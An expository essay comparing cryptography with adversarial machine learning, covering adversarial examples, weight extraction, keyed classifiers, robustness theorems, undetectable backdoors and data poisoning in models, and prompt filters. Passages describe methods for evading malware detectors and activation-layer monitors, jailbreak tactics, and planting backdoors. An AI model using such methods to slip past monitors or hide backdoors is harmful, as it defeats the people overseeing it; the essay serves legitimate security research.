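A program can check whether someone has broken a cipher by testing whether a recovered key decrypts the message. A classifier is supposed to agree with people's judgments, but its designers know those judgments only from a set of labeled examples.

*Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) describes an adversarial example as a disagreement between a classifier $f$ and reality $f^*$. For malware, $f^*$ is what the program does when it runs, and for a photograph it is what a person sees. Nobody can write down $f^*$ for photographs, so researchers usually assume that small changes to the pixels leave the true label unchanged. A test that gave the true label of any picture would be better, but it would also make the classifier unnecessary, as *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Evans, 2019) points out.

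Language models make the problem worse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Many such judges count anything but a refusal as harmful. A strong attack may also fool both the target and the judge, and so be scored as a failure. A defender who used the same judge to filter answers would get a perfect score even if the judge missed harmful ones. Human judges have trouble too, because a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

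Still, defenses also failed where the goal was clear. In the standard image test, the labels are known, each pixel may change by at most 8 out of 255, and a program counts the errors. The lack of a formula for the correct label probably matters more in building a classifier than in testing it. AES's designers knew exactly what the cipher had to do and could choose every step to achieve it. A classifier's designer has only examples, and training determines how the classifier treats inputs between them without anyone choosing that behavior.

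### Who holds a secret

A computer can decrypt an AES-128 block almost instantly if it has the 16-byte key. An attacker who lacks only that key needs about $2^{126}$ steps using the best known attack on the full cipher.

A classifier computes the same function for all its users, and the attacker is one of them. A malware detector, for example, has to scan files from the people who write malware. By contrast, when two people exchange encrypted messages, they want the same thing and the attacker is an outsider.

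A model's parameters, the obvious candidate for a secret, make a poor key, as Carlini explained in an interview on Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025). Cryptographers spent decades ensuring that someone who can have any message encrypted still learns nothing about the key. Nobody trains neural networks with that aim, and Carlini thought it would be "wildly surprising" if they had the same property by chance.

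If a network only multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results, an attacker could set one input to 1 and the others to 0, and read a weight off the output. Many networks also contain neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Carlini's team looks for an input that puts one neuron exactly at its threshold, then measures the slope of the network's output on either side. The difference between the two slopes reveals that neuron's weights, up to a scaling factor.

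This method can recover most of a small network, up to about eight layers deep, if the attacker can send and receive very precise numbers. Production language models don't allow that. A different method works on them but recovers only the last layer. Carlini's team used it on some of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI confirmed that the stolen weights were correct and changed its interface to stop the attack.

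An attacker may not need the model's parameters. They can train substitute models, find images that fool those, and try the same images on the target. In Evans's 2019 figures, 63% of such images made a CIFAR-10 classifier give the wrong label the attacker chose, but only 3% did on ImageNet. Keeping a model secret can therefore slow an attacker down, but it gives far less protection than keeping an AES key secret.

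### Partial progress

Suppose someone guesses an AES key and gets 127 of the 128 bits right. Decrypting with it gives nonsense, as any other wrong key would, so they can't tell they were close. If the output showed which of the key's 16 bytes were right, they could find the whole key in at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ guesses. The Square attack on four-round AES uses a similar clue to test one byte of a round key separately from the others, but adding rounds removes such clues.

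A trained model gives attackers plenty of information about how to change its output. Goodfellow and Papernot describe a classifier that assigns a picture a 99.9% probability of being an airplane and a 0.1% probability of being a cat. A tiny change to the picture changes those probabilities slightly, which shows the attacker how to make "cat" more likely. Training depends on the same smoothness, because it can improve a network only if slightly better parameters give a slightly lower loss. As Carlini put it in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Calculating the gradient for the parameters already includes most of the computation needed to calculate it for the input.

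An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and submitting it again. According to Evans's figures, this took an average of 1,227 queries for each successful CIFAR-10 image, or 227 if the attacker started from images that fooled a substitute model. ImageNet took tens of thousands of queries, which is still little work for a computer.

Attackers can exploit the scores even without gradients. Evans and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files with a program that imitates evolution:

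1. Take a malicious PDF and make many variants by deleting, replacing or inserting parts at random, using pieces of harmless PDFs.
2. Open each variant in a virtual machine and discard those that no longer do any damage.
3. Keep the variants that the detector scores as least malicious, and repeat the process with them.

Inserting one particular piece of a harmless PDF was enough to get 162 of 500 malicious files past the detector. Others needed long chains of changes that random guessing was unlikely to find, but the detector's scores showed which variants were worth keeping. Hiding the scores didn't solve the problem, because other researchers evaded detection using only yes-or-no verdicts.

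Attackers get less feedback to guide them when they target language models. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount. A goal such as "the model gave instructions for a bomb" is either met or not, so the attacker can't measure partial progress. Attackers often work around this by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and hoping that the rest follows. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Language-model defenses have still been broken, so smooth scores make attacks much easier but aren't essential.

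### Classifiers with keys

Several groups have tried to add a secret to classifiers, which normally have none. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, shuffled the pixels of every image in a secret order before passing it to the network, both in training and in use. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed the attacker knew everything except that order. Their images had 784 pixels, which can be arranged in more than $2^{6400}$ ways, too many to try.

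On handwritten digits, the shuffle cut the error rate under attack from 92–100% to 9–18%. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 1% to at most 3%. But Taran and colleagues tested only attacks that follow gradients, and left other kinds for future work.

Later designs scrambled small blocks of the image instead of the whole picture. One of them, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), assumes that the attacker never sees what the model outputs under the correct key. Cryptography assumes a much stronger attacker, who can have any blocks they like encrypted under the real key. A follow-up, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), acknowledges that attacks that don't use gradients can still work without the key. It proposes a vote among several models with different keys.

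In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023), MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya applied the idea to full-size photographs. Their best model labeled 83.4% of unaltered images correctly, about 1.7 percentage points below the undefended model. The key shuffles the 48 color values in each block of four by four pixels, which allows about $2^{203}$ orders, far more than the number of AES-128 keys. To test an adaptive attack, they guessed a key, trained a substitute model with it, and tried the substitute's adversarial examples on the real model. These examples fooled some models less often than attacks that ignored the key.

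This test treats the scrambled classifier like a cipher, where an attacker with the wrong key learns nothing. An attacker can do better by looking for something close to the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) introduced an attack of this kind for someone who has the trained network and its training images but not the key. The attacker replaces the secret step with a stand-in, trains the stand-in until the network labels the images correctly, and then follows gradients through the stand-in and the network together.

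The stand-in doesn't have to match the secret step exactly, because a roughly correct gradient is enough. The attack defeated an earlier keyed defense and worked better than other methods against the new keyed defense proposed in the same paper. Taran and colleagues had argued that nobody could train such a stand-in without seeing the scrambled images. The attack used the correct labels instead, but it also needed the network's parameters, which Taran and colleagues would have kept hidden.

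Keys can make it harder to attack many devices at once, but they don't make any one device hard to fool. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds different keys into different copies of a network, so that an image that fools one copy won't fool the others. It suggests dividing a product into several dozen families, as some makers of pay-TV cards do, because a separate key for every cheap device would be impractical. Replacing a key means retraining the model, whereas a new AES key is 16 random bytes. MaungMaung and colleagues reduced the retraining by adjusting only a small part of the network.

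### What the defender gets for extra work

Each extra key bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 makes encryption about 40% slower and multiplies the number of possible keys by $2^{128}$. Cryptographers call a setting like key length a security parameter. Raising it increases the user's work slowly and the attacker's work exponentially.

Nobody has found a setting for trained models that increases the attacker's work much faster than the defender's. More data and larger networks have raised robust accuracy by a few points at a time, toward a predicted ceiling near 90%. Making the network bigger doesn't put the attacker at a relative disadvantage, because a step of a gradient attack takes about as much computation as a training step on one image, and doubling the size of the network roughly doubles both.

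With adversarial training, the defender does far more work than the attacker. Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps on every training image in every pass through the training set. In their main test, an attack with only 20 steps per image fooled the network on about half of the test set.

Stacking defenses looks more promising, because ciphers also become strong by repeating weak steps. Carlini and the host, Nathan Labenz, discussed a test of this on Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, in which a language model had to write database queries without setting off detectors that watched its internal layers. The attack evaded a single detector and the queries were still good. It also evaded detectors placed on every layer, but the queries were then poor.

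Carlini thought layers of detectors were worth exploring, but warned that some new attack might get past all of them. If ten detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only one attack in ten billion gets past them all. But the failures aren't independent when an attacker searches for an input that fools all ten together. Carlini and Wagner did this on a small scale when they merged a classifier and its detector into one function and attacked that.

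### How often a defense may fail

Guessing an AES-128 key succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$ per try. Suppose a safeguard on a language model stops all but one attempt in 1,000, which would beat most of those that researchers have tested. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

This reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 99% after about 4,600. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

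| Chance of success per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (about $2^{-10}$) | 693 | Under a second |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (about $2^{-20}$) | 693,000 | 12 minutes |
| $2^{-32}$ | 3 billion | 34 days |
| $2^{-128}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $7 \times 10^{27}$ years |

Making the safeguard a thousand times more reliable would therefore gain the defender about 12 minutes. To match AES, the defender would need roughly 12 successive improvements of that size.

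The $2^{-32}$ in the table is the standard for ordinary computer systems in Evans's 2018 comparison. In the same comparison, cryptography requires proofs, system security often has them, and machine learning is marked "making progress?". A cipher's failure rate is the chance that one guess is right, while a classifier's is the share of inputs on which a determined attack works. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between them is so large that this hardly matters.

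If anything, the calculation overstates the classifier's security, because real attackers don't try inputs at random. In one of Evans's 2019 experiments, an attacker wanted adversarial versions of any 10 out of 1,000 images against a model trained to resist attack. This took about 24,000 queries when the attacker tried the images in random order, but only about 20 when it started with those that looked easiest. Carlini said that, to an attacker, 70% robust accuracy means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%.

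Defenders can sometimes tolerate a high failure rate by limiting the number of tries. A four-digit PIN protects a bank card reasonably well because the machine keeps the card after a few wrong guesses. A web service can similarly limit queries to its model, but this doesn't help once an attacker has a copy of the model or a good substitute to practice on.

Carlini pointed out on Cognitive Revolution that a cipher only has to be hard to attack, whereas a model has to be useful first, so low standards among machine-learning researchers don't fully explain the gap. AES decrypts every block correctly, but the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 6% of unaltered images wrong, so an attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2021) lists the failure of models on ordinary variations in photographs as one of three reasons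 for doubting that the field is close to where cryptography was in the 1990s.

### Is the field just young?

Machine-learning security has had less time to develop than cryptography, but this simpler explanation may not account for the difference. Cryptographers had been attacking DES for 20 years when NIST opened the AES competition in 1997, while research on adversarial examples in neural networks began only in 2013. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) asked whether the field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, in which case its own AES might be only a few years away. Carlini's answer was "Maybe not", because the failure rates are so different and because measured distance is a poor guide to what people see.

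There is good evidence that the field has been badly organized. In a 2020 blog post, Carlini complained that new defenses kept making gradient descent fail while their designers argued at length that they didn't. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a case from a leading security conference in which the designers' own attack raised the classifier's accuracy on a sample of images from 92% to 100%, when it should have lowered it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

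Incentives in machine-learning research add to the problem. A reviewer of the study that broke thirteen defenses criticized it because existing techniques had been enough to break them. A cryptographer might instead have faulted the designers for not trying those techniques themselves.

Carlini said on Cognitive Revolution that cipher designers arrived at AES by spending about 20 years repeatedly trying every attack they knew and changing whatever failed. Carlini thought the same process might conceivably work in machine learning, but was skeptical, partly because a model also has to be useful.

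By Carlini's count, machine-learning researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years. They could test their work easily because gradient descent finds a classifier's mistakes automatically, which no tool does for the bugs in ordinary software. Even so, Carlini's chart of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows steady progress until about 2020 and little after that. The model that led the public ranking in April 2026 dates from 2024.

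Time doesn't guarantee progress either. Evans compared the field with alchemy, which lasted from about 700 to 1660. Alchemists had a clear goal (turning lead into gold), an established theory and careful laboratory methods, but the theory was wrong. Their work eventually led to chemistry, so the comparison isn't entirely discouraging.

Rando and colleagues think the problems are getting harder, because researchers have moved from small changes in images to language models that anyone can prompt in any way. They consider several replies. One is that researchers are finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since a model must withhold certain information in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless parts.

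Others argue that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case, which is what matters against an attacker. For people who want to advance the science, they recommend working on narrow, precisely defined problems, where progress is at least measurable.

Like NIST's contest, Mądry and colleagues' public challenge gave outsiders a fixed target. The challenge was well organized and produced a reliable measurement of the network's robustness, but it didn't make the network secure. An attacker can still fool the network on more than half of the images.

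## What cryptographic theorems say about robust learning

No known hardness assumption protects an ordinary image classifier, but theorists have constructed artificial tasks where one protects the classifier. In other constructed tasks, hardness hurts the defender by making a robust classifier infeasible to learn or by letting an attacker hide a weakness inside a model.

These results depend on the difference between having no weakness and having one that nobody can find. AES is safe even though an attacker with unlimited computing power could find the key. A classifier might likewise have adversarial examples that no attacker could feasibly find. Certificates from randomized smoothing give a stronger guarantee because they rule out any adversarial example within the certified radius.

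### A classifier protected by signatures

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved that such classifiers can exist. They define robustness by a game, as cryptographers define the security of block ciphers. A referee trains a classifier, draws a fresh input $x$, and gives the attacker $x$ and its correct label. The attacker can query the classifier, and wins by changing at most $b$ bits of $x$ so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The classifier may refuse to answer, and the defender wins if it refuses an altered input. An attacker can demonstrate a break by winning the game, so a claim of robustness is falsifiable in Naor's sense.

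The construction uses digital signatures. A signer signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Signing a new message without the secret key is infeasible. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Start with any classifier $h$ that does well on ordinary inputs but has many adversarial examples. Change the task so that every input arrives with a signature on it, and use a new classifier that works in two steps:

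1. Check the signature against the input, and refuse to answer if it doesn't match.
2. Otherwise, return $h(x)$.

An attacker who changes only the signature doesn't affect the label, because $h$ still receives the same $x$. An attacker who changes $x$ must forge a signature on the changed version. An attacker with feasible computing power can therefore cause errors hardly more often than $h$ makes them on unaltered inputs. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could search for a valid signature, and the old adversarial examples would work again.

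The classifier also needs the public key, but a learner normally receives only examples. Garg and colleagues solve this by generating a new pair of keys for every input and attaching the public key to it. An attacker might then replace the public key with their own, so they encode the attached key with an error-correcting code, whose redundancy lets the classifier recover the key even after many bits have changed.

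Suppose the encoded key is 10,000 bits long and survives any 1,000 changes, the signature is 512 bits long, and changing 20 bits of $x$ is enough to fool $h$. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs at most 532 changes, 20 to $x$ and 512 to the signature, while an attacker with a feasible amount of computing power fails even with 1,000.

Some systems, such as a car's road-sign reader, must label every input. For these, Garg and colleagues give a second construction in which the label itself depends on a signature. Inputs in class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs in class 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if it finds any valid copy. An attacker who can make only a limited number of changes can't spoil every copy, and would have to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. This construction works only for a task invented for the purpose,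 whereas the first can be added to any classifier.

They also proved a converse. If attackers with unlimited computing power do noticeably better than attackers limited to feasible computation, and the task's examples are easy to generate, then some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve on average. The proof constructs such a problem from the attack itself, which is to find an input within $b$ changes of $x$ that the classifier gets wrong. Proposed answers are easy to check, and the gap between the two kinds of attacker means that answers often exist but are infeasible to find. A defender who wants this kind of robustness must therefore rely on computational hardness.

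### Why photographs carry no signature

A signature protects an input only if someone with the secret key signs it before an attacker can change it. The objects an image classifier has to recognize, such as pandas, don't come with signatures. A manufacturer could build a signing key into its cameras, but a signature would show only that the file came from one of those cameras and that nobody had changed it since. It wouldn't show what is in the picture, and it would stop matching after harmless changes such as cropping.

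The construction also does not make learning more robust, since $h$ is as fragile as before. It protects only against small changes to an input that someone else generated honestly. Every input includes its own public key, so an attacker who can submit a completely new input, such as a malicious file they wrote, can generate a key pair and sign an adversarial example with it.

On some tasks, computational hardness can't help the defender much. Garg and colleagues cite a proof by two members of their team, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, about inputs whose components are statistically independent. It shows that an attacker who is limited in how many components they can change can still find adversarial examples in polynomial time by changing only a small share of them. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the proof doesn't settle the question for images,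 which Garg and colleagues leave open. PGD's success against existing networks is a discouraging sign.

### Tasks where hardness stops the defender

Hardness can also make a robust classifier infeasible to learn. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) and *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) consider five possible reasons why people haven't built robust classifiers, which Degwekar and colleagues call worlds.

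| World | Obstacle | What theorists know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No robust classifier exists | True of some artificial tasks, but people seem to classify photographs robustly |
| 2 | A robust classifier exists, but none runs in a feasible time | True of some artificial tasks |
| 3 | A fast one exists, but learning it takes too much data | Some artificial tasks need more data for robust learning |
| 4 | There is enough data, but training takes too long | True of some artificial tasks, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold |
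| 5 | Nobody has found the right algorithm yet | Possible for photographs |

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in World 4. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a generator whose output only looks random. The generator uses a number $N = pq$, as Rabin's scheme does. It starts from a number that is a square modulo $N$ and repeatedly takes a square root, always choosing the root that is itself a square. For each root, it outputs 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. With $N = 77$ and a starting value of 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0.

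The string includes the starting value, so anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can recompute the bits and recognize the generator's output. If squares modulo $N$ are hard to recognize (the quadratic residuosity assumption), telling the two classes apart is infeasible without the factors. A robust classifier exists because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a random string is almost certainly far from every string it can produce. But no feasible training method can find a classifier that does much better than guessing.

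Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding a component to each input that reveals the label. An ordinary learner uses it to get nearly everything right. When an attacker erases that component, the learner can only guess.

Degwekar and colleagues noticed a gap in this result. The fast classifier that knows the factors tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits, because it has to try every combination of possible changes. They closed the gap with error-correcting codes. In their version, a secret key $k$ determines a function $F_k$ whose output is a single unpredictable bit. The first bit of the AES encryption of $x$ would do. The two classes are

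$$D_0 = \big(0, \mathrm{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big), \qquad D_1 = \big(1, \mathrm{Encode}(x, 1 - F_k(x))\big).$$

Someone who knows $k$ can decode the input and check the last bit, even after an attacker changes an eighth of the bits. Without $k$, a learner who has lost the leading 0 or 1 would have to predict AES outputs. This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist. Replacing $F_k$ with a function that nobody can compute quickly gives a task in World 2.

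### Failures that would yield cryptography

If one-way functions exist, these tasks show that no general method can learn a robust classifier in every case where a fast one exists. They don't show that classifying photographs is such a task. Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is, because they proved that any task in World 4, as they define it, would yield one-way functions, and therefore symmetric ciphers.

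The proof applies the attacker's changes to inputs from each class, producing two collections of altered inputs. A robust classifier can tell the collections apart, so they must differ. If no feasible learner can detect the difference, the pair can be used to build one-way functions by a method cryptographers already knew. If the task has certain further properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

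Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if cryptography emerged from image classification. They suggest the optimistic interpretation that natural tasks are in World 5 and people just haven't found the right algorithm.

The argument is reasonable, but its definition of hardness is demanding. A single attack has to leave every feasibly learnable classifier no better than guessing. Real attacks usually follow the gradient of one model, and the best CIFAR-10 models do far better than guessing even under attack. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover image classification as people have measured it, where training achieves some robustness but not enough.

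### New results on the cost of robust learning

Two results from 2026 make Worlds 3 and 4 look less like general obstacles. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) finds that robust learning needs the same number of training examples as ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor. This holds whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make to each input. A particular task can still need more data for robust learning, because the theorem compares the hardest cases of each kind. The theorem also covers only the number of examples, not the time needed to learn from them.

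In November, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, dealt with computing time for data that follow a bell curve in $d$ dimensions. They consider functions that keep most inputs away from the boundary between classes, so that at most a share $Kr$ of the inputs lie within any distance $r$ of it. Their algorithm finds a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best such function and has a similar guarantee at a chosen distance $r$. When $Kr$ is no larger than about $\varepsilon$, the permitted loss of accuracy, the running time is roughly

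$$d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors in the exponent. That nearly matches what ordinary learning needs in the same setting.

The algorithm fits a polynomial to the data. Calculating how high or low a polynomial can go within distance $r$ of an input is infeasible in general, so Lange and colleagues add a variable, $a$, that stands for distance. They require the polynomial to rise at least as fast when $a$ increases as it does when the input moves in any direction. Setting $a = r$ at an input then gives an upper limit on the values the polynomial takes, with $a = 0$, within distance $r$ of that input, and setting $a = -r$ gives a lower limit. The algorithm keeps these limits close together for most inputs. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't depend on running particular attacks.

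For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, with $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{349}$ steps, far more than trying every AES-128 key would take. Photographs also don't follow a bell curve. The result is therefore evidence that robustness needn't be much harder to achieve than accuracy, but it isn't a method anyone can use on images.

### Backdoors that no feasible test detects

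So far we have assumed that the defender trains the model, but many organizations use models that someone else trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor. Anyone who knows a secret can use the backdoor to get an application approved by changing the application slightly.

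The company can build the backdoor with digital signatures, which Garg and colleagues used for defense. It treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an application on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so the bank can't expose the backdoor by testing. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help either. This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, but someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

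The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the input values. An honest trainer picks the weights $g_i$ at random and fits only the $w_i$ to the data. A dishonest trainer picks each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5, for a secret vector $s$. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the classification.

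Distinguishing the tampered weights from honestly generated ones would require solving a continuous version of learning with errors, which is as hard as worst-case lattice problems. The trainer can use the correct algorithm on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a bank checking the training would also have to check those numbers or supply them itself.

This backdoor has serious limitations. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas large pretrained models have no such simple distribution to compare against. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to learn $s$. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), people without the secret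 can also find adversarial examples that work better than the backdoor.

Even so, the theorem rules out a general test that inspects a finished model and confirms its robustness. If a training method produced perfectly robust networks of this kind, a dishonest trainer could produce a matching network in which every input has an adversarial example, and no feasible test could tell the two networks apart.

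An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule that determines which inputs trigger the bad behavior and reaches the model only through the labels of those examples. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

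Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when recovering the rule meant solving a close relative of learning with errors. The defender still has to get labeled triggers, which may be difficult if they are rare. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write a backdoor directly into the parameters.

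### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see, and explains the method with a program that adds and subtracts modulo some number but gets 15% of its answers wrong.

Suppose the modulus is 100 and you want $47 + 38$, but fear that someone has tampered with the program's answer to that sum. You can pick a random number, say 81, and ask the program for $47 + 81$, which is 28, and $38 - 81$, which is 57. You then ask for $28 + 57$, which is 85. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely, even if you don't know which sums the program gets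 wrong.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a trustworthy prediction for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the answers back to $x^*$. If the model gives 21 at distance 8 from $x^*$ and 25 at distance 10, the answer at $x^*$ is 5. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on nearly all such inputs, and the attacker can't predict which ones the defender will choose. The defender repeats the process and takes the median to remove the occasional bad answer.

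This method needs no labeled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input values, $n$, whereas learning a new linear model from scratch would take about $n$ examples. However, the method can multiply small errors in the model's answers by about $n$, or by roughly $n^{0.9}$ in an improved version that assumes nobody has tampered with the noise in the true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

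Randomized smoothing also averages a model's answers, but only on inputs close to $x^*$. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong on that whole neighborhood without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy, and the smoothed model would then certify the wrong label. Querying the model on distant inputs avoids this only if the true labels follow a pattern that connects those inputs to $x^*$. Nobody knows such a pattern for photographs, so querying the model at two random points on a line through a picture of a panda doesn't help label the picture.

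How much further removal can go depends on the kind of function the model computes. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a related game in which the trigger is a random input. If computing power is unlimited, defending against a backdoor is exactly as hard as learning the function. If it is limited, defense is easier than learning, but impossible for families of functions rich enough to allow obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out what it does.

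Lange and colleagues describe another approach from 2026, testable sanitization, which makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. The defender receives a classifier that is supposed to keep most inputs away from its boundary. The algorithm either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one that provably does. But the guaranteed distance shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For a small color photograph, that factor is nearly 400.

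### How much an artificial example proves

Many of these theorems show only that some bad case exists. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves one about filters that check prompts before a language model sees them. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve.

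Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

That reply is more convincing for backdoors than for robust learning, because a dishonest trainer can build the contrived model that the theorem describes. A theorem about a learning task whose labels hide an AES key is weak evidence about photographs, which nobody designs that way. Garg and colleagues' defense is also weak evidence about photographs, because it works only where someone has arranged for the inputs to carry signatures.

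Bogdanov and colleagues' 2026 result involves a more natural component. It covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, a standard technique. The later layers must not exaggerate small differences or erase large ones, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. A dishonest trainer can choose the matrix together with a secret vector $z$, so that adding $z$ to any input hardly changes the network's output. If the matrix compresses the data enough, even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish this network from an honest one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no attacker with realistic computing power who lacks $z$ can find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those $z$ produces.

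Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, and nobody can feasibly find them. The kind of hardness that Garg and colleagues wanted can therefore occur in a fairly ordinary part of a network, without added signatures. But it protects against only one kind of mistake, in which the network treats two different inputs as nearly identical. It doesn't stop an attacker from slightly changing an image of a panda so that the network labels it a gibbon.

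## Defenses that check permission instead of judging content

A signature check protects Garg and colleagues' classifier, which is otherwise as easy to fool as any other. The check runs before the classifier and doesn't depend on what the input shows. Ordinary security systems routinely use checks like this. A short calculation settles whether a trusted key signed a message, which is a question about permission. Deciding whether the message is malicious requires judging its content, and an attacker can search for a message that is judged wrongly.

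### Why no program detects every virus

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that, for computer viruses, the question about content has no complete answer. A virus is a program that spreads by infecting other programs. The proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect detector, $D$, which examines any program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker can then write a program $P$ that works like this:

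1. Run $D$ on $P$ itself.
2. If $D$ reports a virus, do nothing. If $D$ reports that $P$ is harmless, infect other programs.

Whatever $D$ reports about $P$ is wrong, so no perfect detector can exist, even with faster computers and more training data. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists other questions about malware that no program can answer in every case, such as whether a file contains harmful behavior that occurs only when triggered.

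The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A phone that runs only programs signed by its maker blocks every unapproved virus without having to recognize any of them, but it also blocks harmless programs that the maker hasn't approved. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, notes more generally that "impossible" doesn't mean hopeless, because people can redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

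Cohen's proof also doesn't explain why real detectors fail so often. The malicious PDF files in Evans's experiments got past detectors without using Cohen's trick.

### What signatures and access tokens guarantee

To protect a software update, the vendor signs the new version, and each device checks the signature with the vendor's public key. The device should also check that the version number is higher than that of the installed version, because an attacker could otherwise send an old version with a genuine signature and a known security hole.

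Without the private key, nobody can make an update that the device will accept, unless they break the signature scheme or the hash function, as the makers of Flame did with MD5. But signed software can also do harm when the cryptography works perfectly:

- The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers.
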